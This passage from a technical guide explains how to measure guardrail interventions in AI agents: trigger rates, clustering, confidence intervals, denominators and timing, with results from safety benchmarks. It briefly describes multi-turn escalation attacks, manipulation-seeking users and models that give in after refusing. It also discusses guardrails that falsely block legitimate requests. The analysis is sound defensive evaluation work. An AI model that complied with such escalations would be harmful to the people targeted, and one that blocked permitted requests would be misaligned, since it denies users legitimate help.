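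A model may do harm before a terminal refusal, for example by carrying out three harmful steps and declining the fourth. A model that refuses several times and then gives in has no terminal refusal, so counting only terminal refusals would miss its earlier ones.

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for safety tests, labels each run by its most compliant turn. The five labels, from most to least compliant, are compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. A run therefore counts as a direct refusal only if none of its turns was more compliant than that. This rule is sensible for testing whether a model ever complied, but it is a poor measure of how often the model refused. For one type of test, direct refusals made up 0.0% of about 1,190 runs. The models may still have refused directly on many turns, because a run with even one more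 compliant turn doesn't count as a direct refusal.

Indirect refusals may also be overcounted, because the judge compares each response with the harmful goal of the whole run, without access to the earlier turns. If a run opens with an innocent question, the judge may count an ordinary answer as an indirect refusal.

If ordinary answers counted as compliance, the shop's agent would have no refusals under MUSE's rule, because each of the four conversations contains at least one answer. The same conversations have a trigger rate of 75%, and 25% of them end in a refusal.

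### Rates for a whole system

An operator with several agents also has to choose how to weight them. Suppose one agent has 900 conversations and a trigger rate of 5%, and another has 100 conversations and a trigger rate of 50%. Pooling the conversations gives 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5%. Averaging the two agents' rates gives 27.5%. The pooled rate better describes what the operator's customers experience, and the average is more useful for comparing agent designs.

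Wang and colleagues weight six models equally in their average, which makes sense for a benchmark because the researchers decide how many times to run each model. Feng and colleagues weight two sets of tasks equally. Their over-intervention rate, which tracks false positives, is 19.23% on the harmful set and 0.42% on the harmless set, so their combined rate is the midpoint, 9.83%. An operator whose customers rarely ask for anything harmful would probably have a combined rate much closer to 0.42%.

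Conversations that nobody could classify also affect the denominator. Wang and colleagues left out only 38 of 6,900 multi-turn runs (0.55%), because a content filter stopped the judge and they had no backup label. But these runs were concentrated in the most extreme categories of request, where leaving them out could affect the rates more.

### How a small turn rate becomes a large trigger rate

A guardrail that acts on very few turns can still affect a large share of conversations. If the chance of an intervention on any turn is p, the chance of a turn without one is 1 − p. For independent turns, the chance that all T turns pass without an intervention is (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>, so

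trigger rate = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>.

With p = 2% and T = 20, the trigger rate per conversation is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. An operator could truthfully tell customers that the guardrail interferes with one turn in 50 or with one conversation in three.

The formula assumes that an intervention on one turn doesn't change the chance of an intervention on another, which is rarely true in conversations. A customer who wants help with a threatening letter is likely to ask several times, while a customer asking when a parcel will arrive may never set off the guardrail. At the example's pooled turn rate of 20%, a 20-turn conversation would have a 99% chance of at least one intervention if turns were independent, yet C has none and D has six in eight turns.

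Earlier turns also affect later ones. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) found that the model had given a harmful answer by the end of 54.7% of all conversations, but only 6.64% of those in which it refused the first message. The paper attributes this gap to the refusal staying in the context that the model reads on every later turn. Part of the gap may instead come from requests that the model would have refused at any point.

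When interventions cluster like this, the trigger rate is lower than the formula predicts. This follows from an identity that holds with or without independence:

trigger rate = (interventions per conversation) / (interventions per conversation that has any).

At a 2% turn rate, 20-turn conversations have 0.4 interventions on average. If each affected conversation has exactly one intervention, the trigger rate is 40%, the highest possible. If each has four, the trigger rate is 10%. If every turn of an affected conversation has an intervention, the trigger rate is 2%.

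Suppose 10% of customers have a 20% chance of an intervention on each turn and the other 90% never have one. The average intervention rate per turn is still 2%.

| Turns per conversation | Trigger rate if all customers are alike | Trigger rate if 10% of customers get all the interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 9.9% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 10.0% |

With clustering, the trigger rate soon stops rising, because longer conversations mostly add interventions for customers who have already had one.

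Dependence between turns can also make the trigger rate higher than the formula predicts. If a customer drops a subject as soon as the guardrail blocks it, a second intervention becomes less likely, so the interventions are spread over more conversations. Clustering seems more common, because people usually stay on one subject for several turns.

For the same reason, a trigger rate alone doesn't determine the turn rate. Anthropic put the trigger rate for Claude Fable 5 at less than 5% of sessions. If each session lasted 20 turns, a 5% trigger rate could mean a turn rate anywhere from 0.25% (one intervention in each affected session) to 5% (an intervention on every turn of those sessions).

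### Confidence intervals

Clustering also makes a rate less certain than one based on the same number of independent turns. Six of the eight interventions occurred in conversation D. If D's customer had not contacted the shop that morning, the pooled turn rate would have been 2/32, or about 6%, instead of 20%.

The usual formula for the standard error of a rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), treats every turn as an independent observation. For 8 interventions in 40 turns, it gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 32%. To allow for clustering, the analyst can resample whole conversations, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

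1. Draw N conversations at random from the N in the data, allowing the same one to come up more than once.
2. Divide the total number of interventions in the draw by the total number of turns.
3. Repeat this many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

One draw from the example might be C, C, B and A, which has 2 interventions in 52 turns, or 4%. Another might be D, D, A and B, with 14 in 28, or 50%. There are 256 possible draws, and the middle 95% of their rates run from 1.6% to 70%. Four conversations are too few for a reliable interval by any method, but the width of this one at least shows how uncertain the rate is.

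For conversations of equal length, the effect of clustering has a simple formula. Suppose there are N conversations of T turns. Each turn scores 1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise, and has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between any two turns of the same conversation. The variance of a conversation's total is the sum of T variances and T(T − 1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1 − p):

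Tp(1 − p) + T(T − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Tp(1 − p)[1 + (T − 1)ρ].

If conversations are independent of one another, adding up N of these totals and dividing by the number of turns, NT, gives the variance of the pooled rate:

[p(1 − p)/(NT)] × [1 + (T − 1)ρ].

The expression before the multiplication sign is the variance for independent turns. The other factor, 1 + (T − 1)ρ, is the design effect. A confidence interval that ignores clustering is too narrow by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

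Suppose the observed rate is 2% over 500 conversations of 20 turns, and 10% of customers again get all the interventions. The correlation is the variance of the customers' individual rates divided by p(1 − p), or 0.0036/0.0196, which is about 0.18. The design effect is then about 4.5, so the interval should be about √4.5, or 2.1, times as wide as if the 10,000 turns were independent. Treating them as independent gives 1.7% to 2.3%, but the correct interval is 1.4% to 2.6%. An operator who used the narrower interval might conclude that a rise to 2.5% the next week was a real change, when it could easily be chance.

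The 10,000 turns contain about as much information as 2,200 independent ones. Longer conversations would add little, because with the same correlation, 500 conversations of any length contain no more information than about 2,700 independent turns. To get a more precise rate, the analyst should therefore collect more conversations.

The right unit to resample is sometimes the request or the goal rather than the conversation. Rodríguez and colleagues generated 24 responses to each request in every condition, eight for each of three wordings. They resampled requests to calculate their intervals because responses to the same request tend to be alike. For Qwen3-8B, the refusal rate fell by 43.4 percentage points (interval 32.9 to 53.8) when the model had tools and an instruction to use them. Wang and colleagues resample goals and keep each goal's results from both conditions together. If a goal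 is hard in both conditions, its difficulty then largely cancels out of the comparison.

In real traffic, one person may have many conversations, so conversations may not be independent. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports at least one refusal in 138 of 450 conversations, a trigger rate of 30.7%. The rate was 36.0% for GPT-3.5 and 27.2% for GPT-4. A test that treated conversations as independent gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. When the analysis grouped conversations from the same internet address, which often belong to the same person, the p-value rose to 0.079, and the paper draws no conclusion from the difference between the models. An operator who has user accounts can account for this dependence by resampling users, together with all their conversations.

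## Normalising for length, exposure and kind of request

Dividing interventions by turns only partly normalises the count, because it corrects for how much people use an agent but treats every turn as an equal opportunity for an intervention. Suppose the shop's guardrail intervenes on 1% of turns 1 to 5 and on 4% of later turns. Five-turn conversations then have a turn rate of 1% and ten-turn conversations have a rate of 2.5%, although the guardrail intervenes equally often at any given turn in both. The turn rate would also change if the guardrail checked fewer turns, or if more customers asked for things that the policy forbids.

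### Choosing a denominator

Exposure is the number of times an intervention could have happened or was needed. Different denominators measure different kinds of exposure. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 turns in a week, and a fault stops the guardrail from checking 200 of them. Reviewers read all 1,000 turns and decide that 50 needed an intervention, including 40 that the guardrail checked. The guardrail blocks 32 of those 40 and 19 of the 760 benign turns it checks. Separately, a tool check blocks 12 of the 300 actions the agent attempts.

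| Denominator | Rate | What the rate is good for comparing |
|---|---|---|
| All turns | 51/1,000 = 5.1% | How often customers of different agents run into the guardrail |
| Turns actually checked | 51/800 = 6.4% | Weeks or agents in which the guardrail checked different shares of the turns |
| Attempted actions | 12/300 = 4% | Tool checks on agents that act more or less often |
| Turns that called for an intervention | 32/50 = 64% | How much forbidden content different systems catch |
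| Benign turns | 19/950 = 2% | How often different systems obstruct legitimate requests |

If the operator repairs the fault and nothing else changes, the rate over all turns will rise to 6.4%, while the rate over checked turns will stay the same. The fault also affects the fourth rate. The guardrail caught 80% of the forbidden turns it checked, but only 64% of all forbidden turns. The 80% figure is better for judging the filter, and the 64% figure is better for judging the system.

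To count the turns a guardrail checked, an analyst has to know what it checks. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a guardrail for customer-service agents that checks only tool calls that change something, such as a booking. If the agent promises a refund without calling the refund tool, the guardrail doesn't check the promise.

The last two denominators require someone to label turns independently of the guardrail. *Persona Guardrail* recommends finding examples worth investigating by looking at block rates and at disagreements between the active policy and a trial version running silently beside it. Neither measure estimates false blocks or misses, because both versions can be wrong about the same message.

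*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* measures misses as a share of episodes labelled unsafe, and false blocks as a share of instructions labelled safe. It also measures the share of safe tasks that the agent completes with the guardrail in place, which evaluators can compare with the share it completes without one. An agent may recover from a false block and finish the task, so the false block rate can overstate the harm to the user.

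Which turns call for an intervention also depends on the model. If the model refuses a forbidden request itself, its output contains nothing for a guardrail to block. For this reason, *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset for testing guardrails against written policies, leaves out conversations in which the underlying model refused. It compares how a guardrail handles the same requests alone and as part of the whole conversation. Under one set of financial policies, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had a false positive rate of 9.4% on requests and 4.2% on conversations, while recall barely changed (47.0% and 48.4%). These recall figures cover only requests that the model did not refuse, so they may not apply to all forbidden requests.

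### Conversation length

If one group of conversations is longer than another, length alone can make the two groups appear to differ. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* contains an extreme case. The paper is about conversations in which each message looks acceptable but the whole becomes harmful, for example when a user requests a forbidden procedure in innocent-looking pieces. The paper's term for this is conversational risk accumulation (CRA), and its framework scores each conversation's risk from 0 to 1.

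One test used CoSafe, a public set of 1,800 conversations. The 750 positive conversations, in which the user escalated gradually, all had three user turns, while the 1,050 negative ones all had one. The test measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The risk score had an AUROC of 0.9999 on this test, but the number of turns alone had an AUROC of 1. A language model that read the conversations scored only 0.66. Many of the negatives were direct attacks rather than harmless chats, so a careful reader would have good reason to flag them too.

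The usual remedy is to compare conversations of equal length, but this is impossible in CoSafe because no length includes both positive and negative conversations. The researchers instead compared the 750 positives (attacks) with 132 harmless three-turn chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between real users and a chatbot. The AUROC fell to 0.083, meaning the harmless chats nearly always got the higher risk score. The score depends partly on how far a conversation has moved from its original topic, and the harmless chats moved further than the attacks did. In a separate check, the threshold set on CoSafe flagged all 120 harmless chats in the sample.

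The researchers' own benchmark, CRA-Bench, controls for length by giving every conversation eight user turns. A program generates its 1,200 conversations from templates. Half are attacks, and half are "benign twins" that cover the same topics without any harm building up, so the number of turns and the opening topic do little to distinguish them. On this benchmark, the risk score with its default weights had an AUROC of 0.598. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of attacks also flagged two-thirds of the benign twins.

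Equal length did not remove every misleading clue. In one family of attacks, the user gathers personal facts about a fictional person, while the benign twins are about famous people such as Marie Curie. The name-extraction software found more names in the benign twins, and the AUROC for this family was 0.159. Wording was another clue. A small neural network trained on the benchmark had an AUROC of 0.993, but only 0.829 when trained and tested on a version with rephrased templates, so much of the original result probably came from recognising stock sentences.

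Conversations in live traffic vary in length, but an analyst can compare turns at the same position. In the example at the start of this section, turns 1 to 5 have a rate of 1% in both the short and the long conversations. This works less well for late turns, because the conversations that last that long are not a random sample, and a block may have ended others early.

Another approach is to weight the turns. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark of dialogue quality, tests a scheme in which the first two turns of a ten-turn dialogue have a weight of 0.10 each and the other eight share the remaining 0.80. If a dialogue ends early because the simulated user has got what they wanted, the first two turns keep their weights and the remaining turns share the 0.80, so turns 3 and 4 of a four-turn dialogue have 0.40 each. Weighting interventions this way would keep the influence of the first two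 turns constant, but a block on turn 3 would count four times as much in a four-turn dialogue as in a ten-turn one.

### Retries after a block

An agent that tries again after a block adds to both the numerator and the denominator. Kang and colleagues measured this on 50 simulated airline tasks, running each task four times. In 24 of the tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request. In the other 26 it should make a change, such as a booking, after steps like getting the customer's confirmation. They compared two guardrails. PolicyGuard, their own, reads the conversation and tells the agent what is missing. ToolGuard runs fixed code that has no access to the conversation. With GPT 5.4 as the agent, the 200 runs in each condition gave these results:

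| | No guardrail | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted changes | 153 | 234 | 247 |
| Blocked attempts | none | 173 | 109 |
| Blocks per attempt | none | 73.9% | 44.1% |
| Blocks per run | none | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The agent attempted over 50% more changes with either guardrail than without one. Such increases make the block rate per attempt hard to interpret because the rate depends partly on how well the agent corrects its mistakes, as with the retries in *OSGuard*.

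Retries also make conversations longer, so dividing by turns doesn't solve the problem. On the tasks that required a change, runs without a guardrail averaged 19.3 messages from the agent and the user. ToolGuard added 5.8 messages and PolicyGuard added 3.8. The number of tasks is a safer denominator, since it is fixed before the guardrail acts. In live traffic, the closest equivalent is the number of separate things customers asked for.

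The analyst should also distinguish blocked attempts from final blocks. In *GuardianAgentBench*, if the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the guardrail blocks the tool call permanently and alerts a person. Final blocks per request measure how often the guardrail stopped the agent from acting, while blocked attempts per request measure how much extra work it caused.

### Missing records

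The two guardrails in Kang and colleagues' tests also record blocks differently. ToolGuard leaves each blocked call in the conversation record, with a result that begins "POLICY VIOLATION:". PolicyGuard removes each blocked call from the record and keeps it only in a separate log. Its conversation records therefore contain 136 attempts and no blocks, which would give a block rate of zero. An analyst who took the 109 blocks from the separate log but the number of attempts from the conversation records would get 109/136, or 80%. PolicyGuard would then appear to block a larger share of attempts than ToolGuard, although the true rates are 44% for PolicyGuard and 74% for ToolGuard.

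Kang and colleagues avoid this by keeping two counts. They use all attempts, including blocked ones, to study the guardrail's decisions, and only the calls that went through to study what the agent did.

Their labels have a different limitation, because each call inherits the label of its task. In tasks that required a change, PolicyGuard blocked 95 of 233 attempts (41%), and all 95 count as false blocks. But blocking a booking that the customer has not yet confirmed is correct, even if the agent should make the same booking two turns later. Kang and colleagues read some of the cases and found that the nine blocks in one task included both a correct block and fussy demands for disclosures. In another task, the guardrail rejected a customer's clear confirmation because it wasn't the single word "yes". The 41% therefore overstates the false block rate by an unknown amount.

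A denominator can also leave out whole sessions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall Isn't Enough*, study a personalised assistant that checks its proposed answers against limits the user has confirmed. Their data from live use contain 524 attempted sessions, of which 447 remained after they excluded those with technical failures. They counted 398 sessions as completed and 323 as suitable for evaluating results.

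Suppose a guardrail had intervened in 40 of those sessions. If all 40 stayed in the data, the trigger rate would be 7.6% of attempted sessions but 12.4% of evaluable ones. The rate could also fall. If 30 of the 40 users gave up after the intervention, only ten of their sessions would be among the 398 completed ones, for a rate of 2.5%. An operator who analysed only completed sessions would miss the 30 interventions after which users gave up.

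Tang and colleagues also ran 360 artificial test cases. Their violation rate, which measures how often a system breaks a limit, covers only the cases the system answered. Several simpler systems had no violations once the researchers added a final check, but one of them answered only one of the 360 cases. Tang and colleagues therefore report the share of cases answered alongside the violation rate. Without that share, a system that refused almost everything would look as safe as their own, which answered half the cases and had no violations.

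### Adjusting for the traffic mix

Two guardrails may have different block rates simply because their users ask for different things. Let h be the harmful share of turns, f the guardrail's false positive rate and r its recall. Then

block rate = (1 − h)f + hr.

Suppose two systems have the following rates:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of benign turns blocked (f) | 2% | 5% |
| Share of harmful turns blocked (r) | 80% | 90% |
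| Harmful share of its traffic (h) | 10% | 2% |
| Raw block rate | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| Block rate if 5% of turns were harmful | 5.9% | 9.25% |

X has the higher raw rate, even though Y blocks a larger share of both kinds of turn. X's rate is higher only because its users make five times as many harmful requests per turn. Applying each system's f and r to the same mix of turns removes this effect. Demographers call this direct standardisation and use it to compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations.

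In this example the choice of common mix doesn't affect the ranking, because Y blocks more in both categories. If Y blocked only 70% of harmful turns, it would have the higher overall rate only when less than about 23% of the traffic was harmful. In that case the analyst should report f and r separately, or use the mix that the operator expects.

The adjusted rate can be imprecise if one category is rare. In 1,000 of Y's turns, only 20 would be harmful, and Y would block 18 of them. Even if those turns were independent, a 95% confidence interval for r would run from about 70% to 97%. That uncertainty alone puts Y's adjusted block rate between about 8.2% and 9.6%.

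The method also assumes that turns in the same category are equally difficult for both systems. If X's harmful requests are blatant and Y's are subtle, the difference between 80% and 90% understates how much better Y is at catching harmful requests. Finer categories, such as fraud, self-harm and weapons, reduce this problem but leave fewer turns in each. The same people should label both systems' traffic by the same rules. If each operator instead uses its own guardrail's flags as the labels, r will be close to 100% for both systems.

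Retries can also distort the mix of requests. A user who rephrases a forbidden request four times after a block produces five harmful turns, so a stricter guardrail may appear to receive more harmful traffic. Counting only the first version of each request avoids this.

### Composite scores

Researchers who combine several measures into one score, usually from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, first have to put the measures on a common scale. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), which tests the safety of twelve models, gives the best model on each of four measures 100 points and the worst 0. A model's score can therefore change when the researchers add or remove another model, even if its own behaviour stays the same. Two of the four measures also have a correlation of 0.996, so the combined score in effect counts one quality twice. The paper presents the score only as a description of each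 model's profile.

*DialFork* (2026), a benchmark for finding procedural errors in dialogues, calculates part of its score by comparing each system's error with that of a trivial method, such as always choosing the last turn. Because these reference points are fixed, adding another system does not change the existing scores.

The rule for combining the measures into a composite score also matters. A guardrail that blocks everything has a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 1. The ordinary average of recall and (1 − false positive rate) gives this useless guardrail a score of 0.5, while the geometric mean, here the square root of their product, gives it 0. *DialFork* uses a weighted geometric mean partly because it heavily penalises systems that flag every dialogue or none. The disadvantage is that a zero on any one measure makes the composite zero, even if the system does well on the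 others.

Weighting the parts of a score equally can produce odd results. *ASGuard* (2025), a method for making models resist jailbreaks, has a robustness score that averages three terms: the gain in safety, the absence of any increase in over-refusal, and the preservation of general ability. An unmodified model scores 0.67 by this formula, because it gets 0 for the first term and 1 for each of the others. A reader who expected 0 to mean "no improvement" would badly misread the score.

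The CRA risk score is a published composite with adjustable weights:

CRA = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance.

Drift is the distance from the original topic, disclosure is the amount of sensitive information that has built up, and compliance is higher when the model's refusals are becoming less frequent. The paper recommends choosing weights to suit the application. For example, disclosure should count for more at a company that handles personnel records, and compliance should count for more in a customer-facing agent.

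With the default weights, the composite score had an AUROC of 0.523 on an extended version of CRA-Bench, which is almost chance. A search for better weights raised the AUROC to 0.784, with 95% of the weight on compliance and none on drift. The best composite was therefore almost entirely the compliance measure, which depends on a keyword list to detect refusals.

A composite score can also include a penalty that multiplies the total. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, combines a score for the agent's answer with one for how it gathered evidence. The answer counts for 30% to 50% of the combined score, depending on the type of task. If half of the agent's actions violate the rules, the combined score falls to a quarter. An agent that scored 0.8 would end up with 0.2, below an agent that scored 0.3 without any violations. *GroundEval* also reports the score without the penalty,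 so readers can see that the first agent was accurate but often broke the rules.

None of these composites weights blocks, refusals and modifications, so the next example is constructed. Suppose the share of turns with each kind of intervention is as follows, with no turn having more than one:

| | Blocks | Refusals | Modifications | Score if all count fully | Score if modifications count one-tenth |
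|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 2% | 1% | 12% | 0.150 | 0.042 |
| System Q | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.090 | 0.081 |

The score is the sum of the shares, each multiplied by its weight. P scores higher if all interventions count equally, but Q scores higher if a modification counts for only a tenth as much as a block. The ranking changes when the weight for modifications is 5/11, or about 0.45, so someone who thinks masking an email address is less than 45% as disruptive as blocking the answer should rank Q as the more intrusive system. An operator could base the weight on evidence, such as how many customers leave after each kind of intervention, but choosing it would still involve a judgement about what matters to users.

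Severity weights can also change which guardrail ranks higher. Suppose two guardrails face 100 minor violations and 10 severe ones. The first catches 90 minor and five severe violations, and the second catches 70 minor and nine severe. If all violations count equally, the first catches 86% and the second 72%. If a severe violation counts as much as ten minor ones, the first catches 70% of the weighted total and the second 80%. The second ranks higher whenever a severe violation counts for more than five minor ones.

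The ranking of two systems does not depend on the weights only if one system is at least as high as the other on every component. Otherwise, whoever publishes the score should also report the components and the weights at which the order changes.

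## When interventions occur and whether refusals last

Suppose two guardrails each intervene once in 30 of 100 ten-turn conversations. Both have a trigger rate of 30% and a turn rate of 3%, even if one always acts on turn 1 and the other on turn 9. The first stops users before they have had any help, while the second lets through eight answers, any of which may already contain what the policy forbids.

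The simplest measure of timing is the first intervention turn, the number of the turn on which a conversation's first intervention occurs. Its mean excludes conversations with no interventions. A mean of 3 could come from first interventions that all occur on turn 3, or from equal numbers on turns 1 and 5. Early stopping occurs when an intervention ends a conversation before its normal length.

The hazard gives more detail. It is the chance of a first intervention on a given turn among conversations still running without one:

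h<sub>t</sub> = d<sub>t</sub> / n<sub>t</sub>,

where n<sub>t</sub> is the number of conversations that reach turn t without an intervention and d<sub>t</sub> is the number that have their first one there.

### Conversations that end early

In this example, the shop's agent has 100 conversations, and the analyst follows each for up to three turns:

| Turn | Still running without an intervention | First intervention on this turn | End naturally after this turn | Hazard |
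|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 10% |
| 2 | 60 | 12 | 18 | 20% |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | not needed | 10% |

The raw trigger rate is 25%, and the mean first intervention turn is (10 × 1 + 12 × 2 + 3 × 3)/25, or 1.72. But 48 customers left before turn 3, so the guardrail had fewer chances to act on their conversations. To adjust for this, the analyst multiplies the chances of getting through each turn without an intervention:

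1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 35.2%.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study before it ends, estimates how many conversations would have had an intervention within three turns if nobody had left early. The same adjustment raises the mean first intervention turn to 1.92, because people who leave early are more likely to miss late interventions than early ones.

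The estimate assumes that customers who left would have had the same hazard on later turns as those who stayed. That is doubtful if they leave for reasons related to the guardrail. A customer who leaves after learning when a parcel will arrive would probably never have triggered it, so 35.2% may be too high. If customers leave because they can tell that a refusal is coming, the estimate may be too low. Without the assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the 48 who left would have had an intervention, to 73%, if all of them would have.

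The raw 25% is the share of customers who encountered the guardrail. The adjusted figure is better for comparing two guardrails whose users leave at different times.

Simulated conversations can end early too. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, played a user who pressed the companion to behave harmfully. Liao and colleagues attempted 1,300 dialogues for each model at each of four lengths, 52,000 in all. Gemini's safety filter cut off 819 of them (1.58%), and the published rates of unsafe behaviour exclude them.

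The filter cut off 111 of the 13,000 one-turn dialogues, 196 of the three-turn ones, 250 of the five-turn ones and 262 of the seven-turn ones. If the first turn's hazard of 0.85% had applied at every turn, the filter would have cut off about 760 seven-turn dialogues, so it evidently acted mostly near the start. Since the filter reacts to content, the missing dialogues were probably more extreme than the rest, which would violate the Kaplan–Meier assumption that dialogues cut off early are otherwise like those that continue.

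Too few dialogues are missing to change the averages much. On average, the companions behaved unsafely in 28.1% of completed seven-turn dialogues. This would be 27.6% if every missing dialogue were counted as safe, and 29.6% if every one were counted as unsafe. Missing dialogues matter more for a model with a low rate. GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 69 of 1,279 completed dialogues (5.4%), but its rate could be anywhere from 5.3% to 6.9% depending on how the 21 missing ones are counted.

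Liao and colleagues also recorded the turn on which each unsafe seven-turn dialogue first became unsafe. Only 16% became unsafe on the first turn, and 44% did so after the third. Tests on short chats would therefore include far fewer of the cases where a guardrail is needed.

### Gates before and after the model

*HRGuard* measures how often a guardrail acts and when. Its benchmark has 1,000 five-turn dialogues about personal relationships. In half of them, the user is an attacker who wants help manipulating someone, for example by planning messages that keep a lonely person attached. In the other half, the user is a potential victim who wants to recognise and resist manipulation. The user's five messages are fixed in advance and, in order, give context, make a request, escalate it, ask for a plan and ask for the finished product. Half of the dialogues use indirect wording that makes the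 user's intention less obvious.

Eight models answered these messages with and without two gates:

- Pregate checks the user's messages so far before the model answers. If it fires, the user gets a fixed refusal and the dialogue ends.
- Postgate checks the model's answer. If it fires, the fixed refusal replaces the answer and the later turns are dropped. The researchers applied this gate to finished transcripts.

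For both gates, a judge model labels features of the turn, and each feature has a weight. Financial grooming (using affection to get money) adds 5 points, scheduled follow-up messages add 3 and emotional manipulation adds 2. A safe refusal subtracts 4. The sum is the turn's risk r<sub>t</sub>, and the gate also keeps a running total that fades over time:

c<sub>t</sub> = max(0, 0.85c<sub>t−1</sub> + r<sub>t</sub>).

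The gate fires if the turn's score, r<sub>t</sub>, is at least 5, if the running total, c<sub>t</sub>, is at least 6, or if the turn contains a listed severe pattern, such as a false identity. If three turns in a row score 3 points each, none reaches 5, but the running total goes from 3 to 5.55 to 7.72, so the gate fires on the third turn.

The running total is meant to catch manipulation that builds up slowly, but the benchmark hardly tests this because the median attacker turn scored about 13 to 15 points, far above either threshold. With Llama-3.2-3B, the trigger rate was 49.5% whether the gate used the turn score alone, the running total alone or the full rule.

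Besides the trigger rate over all dialogues, *HRGuard* reports two measures of timing. The mean trigger turn is the mean first intervention turn, counting only the gate's interventions. The early-stop rate is the share of all dialogues with fewer than five responses. The averages across models were:

| Setting | Trigger rate | Mean trigger turn | Early-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgate | 48.49% | 1.84 | 48.14% |
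| General safety prompt and Postgate | 36.73% | 2.16 | 36.26% |
| Pregate and Postgate (Postgate's triggers only) | 22.25% | 1.65 | 22.25% |

In the main tests, the researchers told the system which users were victims, and the gates skipped those dialogues, so the highest possible trigger rate was about 50%. Postgate's rate of 48.49% means that it fired in about 97% of the attackers' dialogues. When the gate had to check all users, the trigger rate for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 49.5% to 53.3% because of false blocks, which affected 7.6% of victims' dialogues.

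The mean trigger turn of 1.84 reflects the script as well as the gate. The first message only gives context and the second makes the request, so, as expected, turn 2 was the most common trigger turn for most models. Real users may take much longer to make their request. The trigger rate and the early-stop rate differ by only 0.35 percentage points, a gap that would be expected if the gate first fired on turn 5 in some dialogues, leaving no later turns to cut.

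With the safety prompt, Postgate fired less often and later because the prompt made some models refuse on their own. That left fewer harmful answers for the gate to stop, and more of those came late. Similarly, the 22.25% in the last row covers only the answers that Pregate left for Postgate. The two gates together must have intervened more often, but *HRGuard* gives no trigger rate for Pregate.

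### Two cells where a gate seemed to fail

The main outcome was harmful compliance, the share of attacker dialogues in which GPT-4o-mini judged that the final transcript gave substantial help with manipulation. It averaged 78.9% with no defence, 52.9% with the safety prompt, 13.0% with Pregate and 10.1% with Postgate. With both gates, the judge found no harmful compliance in 4,000 attacker dialogues. The share of victims who got protective advice stayed at about 86% with either gate or both.

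With each gate used alone, most of the remaining harmful compliance came from one model. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 72.6% with Pregate, compared with 74.0% without it. Qwen2.5-14B's rate was 79.6% with Postgate, compared with 79.4% without it. Excluding these two results, the average rates would be 4.5% for Pregate and 0.2% for Postgate.

A low trigger rate would explain both failures, but *HRGuard* doesn't report the rate for either cell. The refusal rates offer indirect evidence, because every trigger should put a refusal into the transcript. The judge found refusals in 34.5% of Llama-3.1-8B dialogues with Pregate and 34.0% without it, and in 26.2% of Qwen2.5-14B dialogues with Postgate and 25.7% without it. By contrast, refusals rose from 31.0% to 80.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, where Postgate worked. The transcripts that the judge scored in the two failing cells therefore probably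 contained few refusals from a gate.

This could have happened even if the gates had fired. Pregate checks only the user's messages, which were the same for all eight models, so it should have fired about equally often for each. Its failure on only one model suggests a fault in that run rather than something about the model.

If Postgate's published average trigger rate of 48.49% covers all eight models, and none could exceed about 50%, Qwen2.5-14B's rate must have been at least 38%. That many triggers would have raised its refusal rate sharply, so either the average leaves this model out or the judge scored transcripts that lacked the gate's replacements. Two other judges found no such failure for this model, which fits the second explanation. *HRGuard* suggests that the source transcript or the scoring of turns may be responsible.

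An operator can avoid this uncertainty by recording the trigger rate for every model and checking that each logged trigger appears in the delivered text.

### Too early, on time or never

A mean trigger turn can't show whether a guardrail acted at the right time. For that, reviewers have to decide when it should have acted. One method is to mark, in each harmful conversation, the first turn t* on which an answer would give the user enough to carry out the harm. A block before t* is early, a block on t* is on time, and a later block or none at all is a miss. If b is the turn of the block, the score for the conversation is

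- 1 if the block is on time (b = t*);
- b/t* if it is early;
- 0 if it is a miss.

Suppose a user of the shop's agent asks a series of innocent-looking questions about refunds, and the fifth answer would complete a method for fraud. A guardrail scores 1 if it blocks turn 5, 0.4 if it blocks turn 2, and 0 if it blocks turn 6.

Suppose two guardrails each run on 100 such conversations. The first blocks 20 on turn 2 and 60 on turn 5, while the second blocks 80 on turn 1. Each misses the other 20, so both have a trigger rate of 80%, but the first scores 0.68 and the second 0.16.

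Timing scores for harmful conversations need to be paired with a measure for harmless ones, usually the share that the guardrail doesn't block. The two can be combined with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. If both guardrails let 90% of harmless conversations through, their combined scores are 0.77 and 0.27.

Penalizing an early block makes sense if honest customers also ask the first four questions, since a guardrail that blocks them will obstruct many people. It makes less sense if the user says on turn 1 that they plan to commit fraud. An immediate refusal would then be right, but it would score only 0.2 because the dangerous answer would not come until turn 5. Many of the attackers in *HRGuard* state their aim on turn 2, so an early block there may well be correct. Reviewers could instead set t* at the turn where the user's purpose becomes clear, which would give the same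 guardrail a different score.

### Refusals that give way

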